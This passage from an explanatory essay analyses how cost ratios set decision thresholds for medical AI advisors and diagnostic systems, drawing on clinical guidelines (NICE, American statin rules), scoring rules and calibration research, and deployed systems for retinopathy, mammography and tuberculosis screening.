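| Sum of the two costs | 12.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Value of a true positive | 13.1% | 34.5% | 100% (never act) |
| Cost of a false alarm | 8.0% | 9.1% | 0% (always act) |

The man is exactly on the boundary in the bottom row, and the recommendation in the other two rows is to wait. Without bounds, the choice of unit alone determines the recommendation.

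Each unit fits a different kind of disagreement. Suppose all men agree on how bad an untreated cancer is and differ only in how much they mind a biopsy, which each minds equally whether or not it finds anything. If an untreated cancer costs 1 and a biopsy costs c, a false alarm costs c and missing a cancer costs 1 − c more than finding it, so the two costs sum to 1. If men instead mind the biopsy equally but differ in how much they want a cancer found, as a father of young children might, it is natural to hold the cost of a false alarm fixed. Millard and colleagues look at age in prostate screening, where older men have fewer years to gain from detection and a higher risk of complications. Both costs therefore change with age, and their sum may not stay constant.

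The range matters even more. Raising the upper bound from 20% to 50% more than doubles the answer in the top two rows. The rule uses only the ends of the range, so it would give the same answer if 99 men in 100 had a threshold of 5% and one had a threshold of 50% as it would if the men were split evenly between the two.

Minimax regret is also only one of several rules for decisions under ignorance. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that it can select a different treatment from maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case outcome. With costs that sum to 1 and a range of 5% to 20%, minimising the worst-case cost gives a threshold of 17.4%, while minimax regret gives 12.5%.

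Even the best single threshold can do badly if people's costs differ a lot. Dominitz and Manski simulated four equally large groups whose correct thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. With exactly correct probabilities, the best single threshold they tried had a maximum regret of 0.28. Choosing each group's treatment from its costs alone, without using the probabilities, did better, with a maximum regret of 0.20.

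### Averaging over costs

A developer can average over the costs people might have instead of guarding against the worst case. The Brier score already does this if thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the costs again sum to 1. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast s and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy).

- If the person is ill, the advisor misses the case at every threshold above s. The cost of a miss, 1 − t, added up over those thresholds, is (1 − s)²/2.
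- If the person is healthy, the advisor raises a false alarm at every threshold below s. The cost of a false alarm, t, added up over those thresholds, is s²/2.

Both are half the squared error, so the average loss is half the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues print the result without the half, which makes no difference to which model scores better. Millard and colleagues have the costs sum to 2, and the two quantities are then equal.)

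The Brier score makes a value judgment by giving every threshold the same weight. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that no clinician would consider many of the cost ratios implied by these thresholds plausible. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. If every threshold lies between 5% and 20%, forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to the same action, so their score treats both as 20%.

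Averaging loss over only the disputed thresholds can reverse the ranking that the Brier score gives. Experts disagree about whether women should consider tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, when their risk of the disease reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had tuned to a 2% threshold. The tuned model had the worst Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others), but its average loss over thresholds between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than theirs.

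Averaging over a restricted range of cost ratios excludes the absurd ones, but someone still has to choose the range and the weights within it. Log loss gives more weight to extreme ratios than the Brier score does, so choosing between these two standard scores also means choosing how to weight costs.

These averages also rank models, which is a different task from advising a patient. To get a threshold, the developer has to average people's costs. If each person's costs sum to 1, the best single threshold is the mean of people's thresholds. An even spread from 5% to 20% gives 12.5% again, but if three quarters of men had a threshold of 5% and the rest 20%, it would be 8.75%. The developer has to ask people to find out which distribution is closer to the truth.

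A plausible range of thresholds makes the modelling easier. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that calibration within that range may be enough. An advisor for these men could confuse 60% with 80% without doing harm, because no plausible threshold lies between them.

### Forecasts for people whose costs are unknown

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good Brier score is not enough to make forecasts useful to people whose costs the forecaster doesn't know. In a medical version of the paper's example, 50 of 100 patients are ill. An advisor gives each patient a probability of illness of either 0% or 100%, and is right for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone the base rate of 50%.

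A clinician with a cost ratio of 9 acts at a risk of 10% or above. Following the advisor leads to 10 misses and 10 false alarms, which is as bad as 100 false alarms. With the base rate, the clinician would have treated everyone, causing 50 false alarms. The advisor's forecasts scored better but led to twice as much harm, because 20% of the patients with a stated risk of 0% were ill.

Calibration prevents this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if forecasts are well calibrated, nobody who acts on them does much worse than by acting on the base rate, whatever their costs. They define U-calibration error as the largest such shortfall for any possible user, within a fixed scale of costs. An algorithm can limit this error's growth over T forecasts to roughly the square root of T. No algorithm can guarantee that for ordinary calibration error, which an adversary can force to grow at least as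 fast as T^0.528.

Doing no worse than the base rate is a modest guarantee. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that a calibrated predictor can be completely uninformative. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced a higher standard, called omniprediction. The developer trains one model without specifying any costs and calibrates it within many subgroups as well as overall. When someone later supplies a loss function, which assigns a cost to each combination of action and outcome, a simple formula turns the model's probability into an action. For a broad class of loss functions, the resulting actions do almost as well as the best rule from a chosen comparison class, even if that rule was trained for that particular loss. So one heart model could inform decisions about both daily aspirin and cardiac catheterisation, which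 carry very different risks.

In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), as in the original work, the action is whatever minimises the expected value of a given loss, so someone still has to supply the loss function. This research strongly supports giving everyone good probabilities, and training on probabilities instead of verdicts. But even with a perfect omnipredictor to give the man his 8%, deciding whether to have the biopsy would still require a cost ratio.

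### A declared safety-weighted default

If no threshold is neutral, a developer can choose a cautious one and say so, as Yamin and colleagues recommend for emergency triage. A missed emergency can be irreversible, while an unnecessary visit usually takes some time and money. A missed emergency is also harder to correct, because a doctor sees the person who makes an unnecessary visit, but perhaps nobody sees the person who stays at home. Users can also challenge a ratio that is stated, such as "this advice treats a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit", whereas they would have to do the algebra to find the ratio implied by Youden's index.

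The main objection is that over-referral also does harm. At a threshold of 5%, the angiography model flagged 98.2% of the Calgary patients. Chunta and colleagues cite a trial in which major complications occurred in 1.9% of patients who went straight to angiography and 0.5% of those who had the scan first. If the same difference held in Calgary, sending 982 of every 1,000 patients straight to angiography would cause about 14 extra major complications. About 850 of those 982 patients would not otherwise have had the procedure within 90 days. The cautious threshold for this decision is therefore high, so "err on the side of safety" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the action.

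Emergency visits are much less dangerous, but the number of false alarms can be large. On the triage vignettes, where one in nine cases was an emergency, a more cautious model than ChatGPT Health raised 3.2 extra false alarms for each extra emergency it caught. If only 1 in 100 of a chatbot's users had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 39. Some of the harm from these false alarms falls on other patients in the waiting room, whom the user's own cost ratio may leave out.

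These harms are a reason to include the full harm of over-referral in the cost of a false alarm. Even then, a default ratio above 1 remains possible, and a ratio of 10 may be justified for a visit to the emergency department. That ratio would not apply to catheterisation, so the developer would have to state and defend a separate ratio for each action the advisor can recommend.

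## Should the advisor use the threshold in a clinical guideline?

For some actions, a guideline panel has already published a threshold, so the developer doesn't have to invent a ratio for the two errors. The panel's threshold is a reasonable default, but only if the advisor measures risk the way the panel did and tells the person where the number came from. The threshold may reflect budgets or an outdated risk calculator as well as how the panel weighed the two errors.

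### How panels choose a threshold

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a threshold of 3% for suspected cancer. If a patient's symptoms indicate at least a 3% chance of cancer, the GP should generally refer them urgently or order an urgent test such as an endoscopy. NICE explains that the recommendations in its previous guideline were based on a wide range of risks, few of them below 5%. The panel wanted a lower figure to improve diagnosis, considered the financial and clinical costs of investigating more people, and agreed on 3%.

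NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes this approach as consensus-based and pragmatic, and says stakeholders found it broadly reasonable. But *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, complains that the panel gave no cogent argument for applying 3% to simple combinations of symptoms when more sophisticated risk assessment was possible.

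Few guideline panels have explained how they chose their thresholds. Yu, Vollenweider and colleagues (2013), in *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations*, searched a guideline database in 2011 and found 133 guidelines that recommended treatments for common chronic diseases. Only 20 used a risk calculator to decide whom to treat. Of those, one weighed benefits against harms quantitatively, three reported considering patients' preferences, and 11 didn't clearly refer to harms. An American stroke guideline took its thresholds from a national cholesterol guideline, and Yu and colleagues couldn't tell how the cholesterol panel had chosen them.

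Those figures are old, and panels now have better tools. Many use methods from the GRADE Working Group. The group's *GRADE Guidance* (Wiercioch, Morgano and colleagues, 2025) is about decision thresholds, meaning the boundaries between trivial, small, moderate and large effects of a treatment, not the risks at which a patient should act.

Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, explain the calculation. The panel rates how bad an outcome is on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). If that rating is d, the boundaries, as absolute changes in risk, are:

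- trivial to small: 0.073 − 0.061d
- small to moderate: 0.180 − 0.146d
- moderate to large: 0.338 − 0.271d

The coefficients come from *Defining decision thresholds for judgments on health benefits and harms* (Morgano, Wiercioch and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study in which 288 clinicians, researchers, patient representatives and others judged the size of effects in case scenarios. Panel members can also state the boundaries directly, preferably before they see the treatment's actual effect.

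For a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, d is 0.42 and the boundaries are 47, 119 and 224 cases per 1,000 people. For bleeding inside the skull, d is 0.88 and the boundaries are 19, 52 and 100. If a drug prevented 70 clots per 1,000 people and caused 70 of these bleeds, the panel would call the benefit small and the harm moderate. Dividing the clot boundaries by the bleed boundaries shows that the method gives one bleed the same weight as roughly 2.2 to 2.5 clots.

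A panel could also convert a boundary into a level of patient risk. If a drug prevents 80% of clots, its benefit is more than trivial once a patient's risk exceeds 47/0.8, or 59 per 1,000. But that figure leaves out the harms, and Suzumura and colleagues describe the overall balance of benefit and harm as a remaining challenge. With GRADE's method, a panel makes one part of its reasoning public but still sets the patient's threshold by judgment.

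### The ratios behind 3% and 2%

Breast imaging has an even lower threshold than suspected cancer. Radiologists classify what they see with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). In Health Bureau's *Management of Mammography Results*, a table from the Hong Kong government, a finding with up to a 2% chance of cancer leads to another look in six months, and anything above 2% leads to a specialist who considers a biopsy. The formula from the first section converts these thresholds into cost ratios:

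| Rule | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most of NICE's earlier cancer recommendations | 5% or more | 19 or less |
| NICE's current rule for urgent referral | 3% | 32 |
| BI-RADS, considering a biopsy | 2% | 49 |

The ratios apply only to the choices the panels had in mind. A woman whose scan shows a 1.5% risk gets another scan in six months, so a "miss" is mainly a delay. The ratio of 49 therefore means that delaying a cancer diagnosis is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If she is unlikely to come back for the second scan, a miss is worse and the threshold should be lower.

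NICE's 3% threshold doesn't cover every cancer decision either. The panel used a lower, unspecified threshold for children and young people, and didn't apply the 3% to tests that GPs can easily order, such as the prostate-specific antigen test. It also isn't a threshold for biopsy. An advisor that applied it to the two men with an 8% risk of high-grade prostate cancer would send both for a biopsy, including the one who would accept only 4 unnecessary biopsies per cancer found.

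It is also unclear whether the 3% rule should apply to a group's average risk or to each person's estimated risk. NICE's figure is the average risk among people with a given set of symptoms. Suppose 1,000 people share symptoms with an average risk of 3%, and a good model splits them into 500 people at 1% and 500 at 5%. Following the guideline means referring all 1,000. An advisor that applies 3% to each person's own estimate refers only 500 and finds 25 of the 30 cancers. With a cost ratio of 32, referring only those 500 is better if the estimates are right. But it means telling the other 500 to skip a referral that the guideline recommends, and five of them have cancer. Until someone has validated the model on patients like these, I think the advisor should use its own estimate to add referrals but not to withhold them.

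### Why prevention needs a different formula

The threshold for statins, which lower cholesterol, depends on how much of the risk they remove, as in the heart drug example in the first section. A statin burdens everyone who takes it but prevents only some heart attacks and strokes, so the diagnostic formula doesn't fit.

Let p be the risk of such an event over some period, r the share of that risk that treatment removes, L the loss from the event, and H the harm of treatment over the same period, including side effects and the nuisance of taking it.

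- Treatment prevents an expected loss of p × r × L.
- It costs H, whether or not the event would have happened.

Treatment is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than H, so the threshold is:

t = H / (r × L)

If a statin cuts the risk by a quarter, and taking it for ten years is one hundredth as bad as having a heart attack, the threshold is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. The diagnostic formula with a cost ratio of 100 would give about 1%, which is too low because it would be right only if the statin prevented every heart attack.

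The formula also works in reverse. A threshold of t implies that the event is 1/(r × t) times as bad as the treatment. This is also the number of people at the threshold who have to take the drug to prevent one event:

| Threshold | If treatment removes 25% of the risk | If it removes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 133 | 83 |
| 5% | 80 | 50 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 |

The 40% column matches an estimate from NICE. According to Pulse, NICE calculated that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 of them avoid heart disease or a stroke. Without treatment, about 50 would have had one or the other.

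### The statin thresholds now in force

American and English doctors now use different risk scores, thresholds and time horizons for the same drugs. The American rules come from the *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026), which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The English rules come from NICE, which last reviewed them in 2023.

| | United States | England |
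|---|---|---|
| Risk score | PREVENT | QRISK3 |
| Main ten-year threshold | 5%: recommended | 10%: offer a statin |
| Below it | 3% to 5%: reasonable after a discussion | Don't rule it out if the person wants one or the score may be too low |
| 30-year or lifetime risk | At ages 30 to 59, a 30-year risk of 10% can justify a statin | For discussion and motivation only |

The American panel started at 3% for both practical and medical reasons. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, lists three. PREVENT's risk estimates are 40% to 50% lower than those from the pooled cohort equations, the calculator it replaced. A 3% threshold on PREVENT selects about as many people as a 5% threshold did on the old calculator. In trials of people without cardiovascular disease, statins did more good than harm at ten-year event rates of 3% or above.

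NICE's 10% threshold is harder to explain as a balance of benefit and harm. NICE found that about 16% of people on high-intensity statins report muscle pain, but that the drug causes it in only about 1.3%. At a risk of 10%, using NICE's estimate of the benefit, statins would prevent about 40 events per 1,000 people and cause about 13 cases of muscle pain. If muscle pain were the only drawback, 10% would be the right threshold only if one case were about three times as bad as a heart attack or stroke. Rarer side effects and the bother of a daily tablet add to the harm, but the panel didn't rely on them. It found statins cost-effective below 10% but kept the threshold because only about half the people above it were taking lipid-lowering drugs. The panel decided that raising that share would achieve more than lowering the threshold.

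### The case for using the guideline

A guideline's threshold is public, so people can challenge it. Stakeholders commented on NICE's 3% threshold, and critics attacked it in print. NICE has also revised thresholds before, lowering the one for statins from 20% in 2006 to 10% now. By contrast, a language model's default threshold can change when a hospital adjusts the reasoning level, possibly without anyone noticing.

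Clinicians also know these thresholds, so when an AI advises a patient to seek an urgent cancer referral, the GP can check the advice against the rule the practice already uses. Courts often consult guidelines when they assess whether care was adequate, so a developer who departs from one needs a good reason. Using the same published threshold for everyone also stops an advisor from quietly applying a stricter one to some groups, though a badly calibrated risk score could still have that effect.

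A panel can also weigh things an individual can't easily judge, such as the long-term safety of a drug or the effect of extra referrals on waiting times.

### Where the guideline's threshold goes wrong

**A guideline's threshold is meant for a particular risk score.** *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used national survey data to separate the effects of the new calculator, PREVENT, from those of the new thresholds. With PREVENT and the old 7.5% threshold, 10.4 million fewer American adults would be taking or recommended a statin. Lowering the threshold to 5% adds back 7.4 million, leaving a net fall of 3.0 million. A language model that learned the old threshold from its training data and looks up the new calculator online could easily make the mistake of combining them, while correctly citing a real guideline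 and a real score.

At the 5% threshold, the share of adults taking or recommended a statin falls by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among white adults. Diao and colleagues suggest that this is because PREVENT does not use race, whereas the old equations assigned Black adults a higher baseline risk.

Scores can also predict different outcomes. PREVENT's estimate for statin decisions covers heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary disease, while QRISK3 also counts angina and transient ischaemic attacks ("mini-strokes"). The average QRISK3 event is therefore less severe, which is a reason to set a somewhat higher threshold for QRISK3, even if both panels had the same values.

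**The time horizon changes who qualifies for a statin.** When Diao and colleagues include everyone who meets the looser American criteria, they find 20.8 million more adults taking or recommended a statin, mostly because of the 30-year rule. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a separate analysis in which nearly 25 million more people become eligible. That analysis found 16 million people aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10% and a ten-year risk below 3%.

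The two American thresholds are closer than they look. If the harm of taking statins builds up evenly, 30 years of tablets do three times as much harm as ten, so a 30-year threshold of 10% corresponds to a ten-year threshold of about 3.3%. The main dispute is whether treatment can wait, since much of a 40-year-old's 30-year risk comes after 50, and the person could start the tablets then. Supporters of the American rule reply that damage from cholesterol accumulates and that early treatment prevents more of it. NICE's panel decided not to base treatment on lifetime scores because it couldn't reliably assess their accuracy.

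Guidelines conflict on when to start a statin. A 45-year-old with a ten-year risk of 2% and a 30-year risk of 12% could reasonably start one under the American guideline, but a doctor following NICE's wouldn't routinely offer it, though the patient could ask.

**The guideline's threshold may reflect the health service's priorities.** *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* models the lowest risk in each country at which statins probably do more good than harm, and leaves national panels to adjust it for their targets and resources. Such adjustments are legitimate, because money spent on one patient isn't available for another. But suppose a woman with a 7% risk asks whether a statin would be good for her. Answering "no, you're below the threshold" is misleading if the threshold reflects those priorities.

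**Most questions have no guideline threshold to use.** Only 15% of the treatment guidelines that Yu and colleagues reviewed tied treatment to a risk calculator. Many others rely on lists of symptoms, test results or stages of disease. An advisor can follow such a list, but it can't work out a cost ratio from it without knowing the risk of patients who only just qualify for treatment. A developer who applied NICE's cost ratio of 32 to an unrelated emergency would be making their own decision, even if they cited the guideline.

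**Patients' own thresholds vary widely.** Djulbegovic and colleagues show how widely for rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding. In a trial of people who had already had a clot, 7.1% of those on placebo had another within 6 to 12 months, against 1.3% of those on the drug, which therefore removed about 81% of the risk. It raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. The threshold depends on how a patient compares the two:

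| How the patient sees it | Threshold for taking the drug |
|---|---|
| A bleed is as bad as a clot | 5.9% |
| A bleed is three quarters as bad (most patients) | 4.4% |
| A clot is as bad as 22 bleeds | 0.3% |

These comparisons come from studies of patients' preferences. Some patients wouldn't accept any extra bleeding to prevent a clot, so the drug wouldn't suit them however high their risk of a clot. A single threshold of 3% would fit someone who thinks a clot is about twice as bad as a bleed, but it would be slightly too low for the typical patient.

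Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that the thresholds agree quite well with guidelines, which classify a recurrence risk of 3% as low, 15% as intermediate and 30% as high. I don't find this convincing, because the guidelines' risks are over five years and the trial's figures cover a year at most.

The spread of patients' preferences about statins is harder to measure. About half of the people in England above the 10% threshold take lipid-lowering drugs, but NICE can't tell whether the rest declined them, stopped taking them or were never offered them. Blumenthal and colleagues cite the distribution of patients' preferences as a reason for individual discussions across a broad range of risk.

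Some of the variation in thresholds comes from differences in how well treatment works, not from differences in values. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) points out that statins work less well in some groups. By the prevention formula, people in those groups have higher thresholds.

### When a guideline default is defensible

An advisor can defend a guideline's threshold as its default if:

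- It is recommending the action that the panel considered. A threshold for referral doesn't justify a biopsy.
- Its risk estimate comes from the panel's score, or the developer has shown that the two agree near the threshold. The software matters too: in October 2025 NICE removed its reference to the online version of QRISK3, because health professionals shouldn't use that version for direct patient care.
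- The person belongs to the population that the guideline covers. The American thresholds, for example, are for adults aged 30 to 79 who have no known cardiovascular disease and whose LDL cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL.
- The guideline is current and applies where the person receives care.
- The person hasn't expressed a preference that points the other way.

The last condition comes from both statin guidelines, which tell doctors to discuss the person's preferences before treatment starts. An advisor that turns "offer a statin at 10%" into "take a statin at 10%" leaves out this part of the recommendation. When the estimate is close to the threshold and the decision can wait, the advisor has good reason to ask about preferences before recommending anything.

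An advisor that uses a guideline's threshold should name the guideline and its year. It should give the threshold alongside the person's risk and the period that risk covers. It should express the trade-off in numbers of people, since few readers will work out a ratio from a percentage. It should also mention any known reason for the threshold other than the patient's health, and any major guideline that would give different advice.

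For someone in England with a QRISK3 score of 7%, the advisor could say, "Your risk of a heart attack, stroke or related illness in the next ten years is about 7%. Under NICE's 2023 guideline, doctors should offer a statin at 10% or above, but you can have one below that if you want. If 1,000 people with your risk took a statin, about 28 would avoid one of these illnesses and about 13 would get muscle pain from the drug. NICE kept the threshold at 10% to focus on people at higher risk, although it found statins cost-effective below that. American guidelines use a different score and recommend treatment at lower risks."

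## How do deployed diagnostic systems set their thresholds?

Clinics, hospitals and screening programmes already use AI to analyse retinal photographs, mammograms, chest X-rays and patient records. Somebody has chosen the threshold at which each system raises a flag, just as guideline panels choose thresholds for other people.

| System | Who sets the cutoff | On what grounds | Who can change it |
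|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy screening | The manufacturer, with a regulator's clearance | Minimum accuracy, fixed before a trial | The manufacturer, normally with the regulator's agreement |
| Mammography in a Swedish trial | The trial team | Which scans need a second radiologist | The screening programme |
| Tuberculosis X-rays | Each screening programme | Cases found, laboratory capacity and cost | The programme |
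| Sepsis alerts | Each hospital system | Local testing, from a starting point the vendor suggests | The hospital system |

Most of these systems produce a score rather than a calibrated probability, so their owners choose a cutoff on the score. You can estimate the cost ratio a cutoff implies by counting how many extra false alarms a lower cutoff would cause for each extra case it found.

### Retinopathy: the manufacturer fixes the cutoff

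Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, it gives a result on the spot without a specialist. Patients who test positive should then see one.

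The trial behind it, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. The targets, set in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5% for more-than-mild retinopathy. The system reached a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Because the sensitivity interval extends below 85%, the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. In April 2018, the system became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, by the manufacturer's count, and that the manufacturer accepts liability for its results by contract.

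Minimum sensitivity and specificity don't determine the cutoff, because more than one cutoff can meet both requirements. For example, a cutoff with 86% sensitivity and 95% specificity would pass, and so would a lower one with 95% sensitivity and 84% specificity. In the trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease, so among 1,000 similar people the lower cutoff would find about 21 more cases and refer about 84 more people unnecessarily, or about 4 unnecessary referrals per extra case. A patient who considers a missed case more than 4 times as bad as an unnecessary referral would prefer the lower cutoff, and one who considers it less than 4 times as bad would prefer the higher one. The manufacturer makes the choice for both patients.

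The actual results suit a wide range of patients. In a population like the trial's, about 4.2% of people with a negative result would have the disease. Someone who thinks a missed case is more than about 23 times as bad as an unnecessary referral should therefore skip the software and see a specialist. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had the disease, that limit would rise to about 64. But many people with diabetes never get a specialist examination, and for almost anyone the software is better than no examination.

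With a fixed cutoff, the accuracy figures from the trial apply to the product the clinic is using. The clinic can't change the cutoff by accident, but it also can't raise it to reduce referrals when local eye specialists have a six-month waiting list.

### Mammography: the cutoff decides how many people look

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0, which estimates each scan's risk of cancer. An earlier Swedish study, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), used an AI system with scores from 1 to 10.

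In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent scans with a low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support, but they still decided which women to recall for further tests. So a false positive at the routing cutoff takes up a radiologist's time for a second reading, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary biopsy.

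The cutoff also determines the workload. If a tenth of scans go to two radiologists and the rest to one, 100 scans take 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The risk is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that 79.9% of a sample of 1,254 breast cancers had the top score of 10. Only 40.0% of the interval cancers did, meaning those that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. A programme that reserved double reading for scores of 10 would have given a fifth of the 1,254 cancers a single reader.

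*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI in the Swedish trial detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. According to epocrates, specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Higher sensitivity at the same specificity is normally better however missed cancers are weighed against false positives, so the trial team could show an improvement without stating that weighting.

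The benefit to patients is less certain. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% difference was not statistically significant, although the trial did show that AI-supported reading was non-inferior. The rates and sensitivities together imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of about 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that a later screening round would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer leads to unnecessary treatment, which the false-positive rate doesn't count.

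Other researchers have set the cutoff to match radiologists' performance. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested two cutoffs on more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, one matching the average first reader's sensitivity (63.7%) and the other matching the average first reader's specificity (97.8%). This approach keeps the change acceptable to staff, but it also preserves part of the existing trade-off between missed cancers and false positives, even if nobody has ever justified that trade-off.

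### Tuberculosis: each programme calibrates its own cutoff

Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) in people aged 15 and over. The software can replace a human reader, and people who score above the cutoff go on to a confirmatory test, usually of their sputum. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO didn't set a common cutoff because accuracy varied considerably between settings, even for the same product at the same score.

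WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a toolkit from 2021, explains how a programme can find its own. In the version that recruits new participants, the steps are:

1. Choose one setting and one population, such as the people who visit a mobile X-ray van in a poor urban area.
2. X-ray everyone who is eligible and record the software's score.
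3. Test everyone for TB, including people with low scores. Otherwise the study can't count the cases that the software misses.
4. Continue until the study has enough TB cases to measure sensitivity precisely.
5. For each possible cutoff, calculate the sensitivity, specificity, missed cases, unnecessary tests and testing cost.
6. Choose a cutoff that suits the programme's aims and budget.

Step 4 requires many participants where TB is rare. To measure a sensitivity s to within 5 percentage points, a study needs about 1.96² × s(1 − s)/0.05² people with TB, which is 138 if s is 90%. Finding that many cases means recruiting about 690 people at a prevalence of 20%, 6,900 at 2%, and 27,600 at 0.5%. The toolkit also allows a smaller study that selects known cases and healthy people separately, but these participants may not resemble the people the programme will screen.

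The toolkit illustrates step 6 with a fictional prison system where 3% of people have TB and each test costs $20. A cutoff of 10 misses 14 cases, about 0.5% of the total, but testing costs $1.8 million. A cutoff of 99 reduces the testing cost to about $63,000 but misses 93% of cases. The accompanying online tool prices the unnecessary tests but not the missed cases, whose cost WHO acknowledges is less concrete, so the programme has to supply that cost itself. The tool also displays Youden's index. Choosing the cutoff that maximises this index would, at 3% prevalence, treat a missed case as about 32 times as costly as an unnecessary test.

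#### What prevalence does to a sensitivity target

Many programmes start from a target sensitivity. For its 2021 recommendation, WHO compared products at cutoffs that gave 90% sensitivity (WHO, *Summary of the evidence and rationale*). *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) reports that WHO advises programmes to define a target that fits their context and then calibrate the cutoff locally.

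Programmes that use the same target everywhere weigh the two errors differently in different places. By the slope rule in the first section, the cost ratio implied by any point on the ROC curve equals the odds against disease divided by the curve's slope there. The odds against TB are 49 to 1 in a community where 2% have it, and 5.7 to 1 in a clinic where 15% do. If the curve is the same in both places, a 90% target implies that a miss in the community is almost nine times as bad, relative to an unnecessary test, as a miss in the clinic. Different ratios may be reasonable, since WHO notes that a miss has different ethical consequences for people who didn't seek care, but a programme should choose the difference deliberately. The curve may also differ, because TB in the community tends to be at an earlier stage and harder to see.

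#### How a programme in Manila chose 32

A full calibration study is too slow for some programmes. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method from a mobile screening project that Médecins Sans Frontières and the local authorities ran in Tondo, a district of Manila.

The team first set the threshold for its software, CAD4TB version 7, to match its radiologists, who had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for testing. The 224th highest score among those X-rays was 27, and the team started slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases. But the laboratory could test only 30 referred people a day, and the project screened up to 87. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The project also bought two more testing machines, since the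 threshold partly depends on the number of machines when capacity is the limit.

Eight months later the project was within its capacity, and the team raised the cutoff again to save tests. Only 1.5% of the people tested with scores of 28 to 31 had TB, compared with 3.5% of those with scores of 32 to 35. The team settled on 32. Its counts at other cutoffs show the trade-off:

| Lowering the cutoff | Extra tests | Extra TB cases found | Unnecessary tests per extra case |
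|---|---|---|---|
| From 60 to 40 | 616 | 62 | 9 |
| From 40 to 32 | 561 | 19 | 29 |
| From 32 to 28 | 402 | 7 | 56 |

By choosing a cutoff of 32 over 40 or 28, the team implicitly treated a missed case as about 29 to 56 times as bad as an unnecessary sputum test, which corresponds to a probability threshold of roughly 2% to 3%. The figure of 56 is imprecise because it rests on seven cases. The manufacturer's recommended cutoff of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%), which the team considered unacceptable.

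These counts include only people who scored at least 28. People who scored lower and had no symptoms did not get a sputum test, so nobody knows how many cases the project missed among them. Interviews with staff also revealed a harm from false alarms that the price per test doesn't include. Many people in Tondo move often, so if false alarms keep the laboratory busy and delay results, some patients with TB will have left before anyone can treat them.

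#### Software updates can undo the calibration

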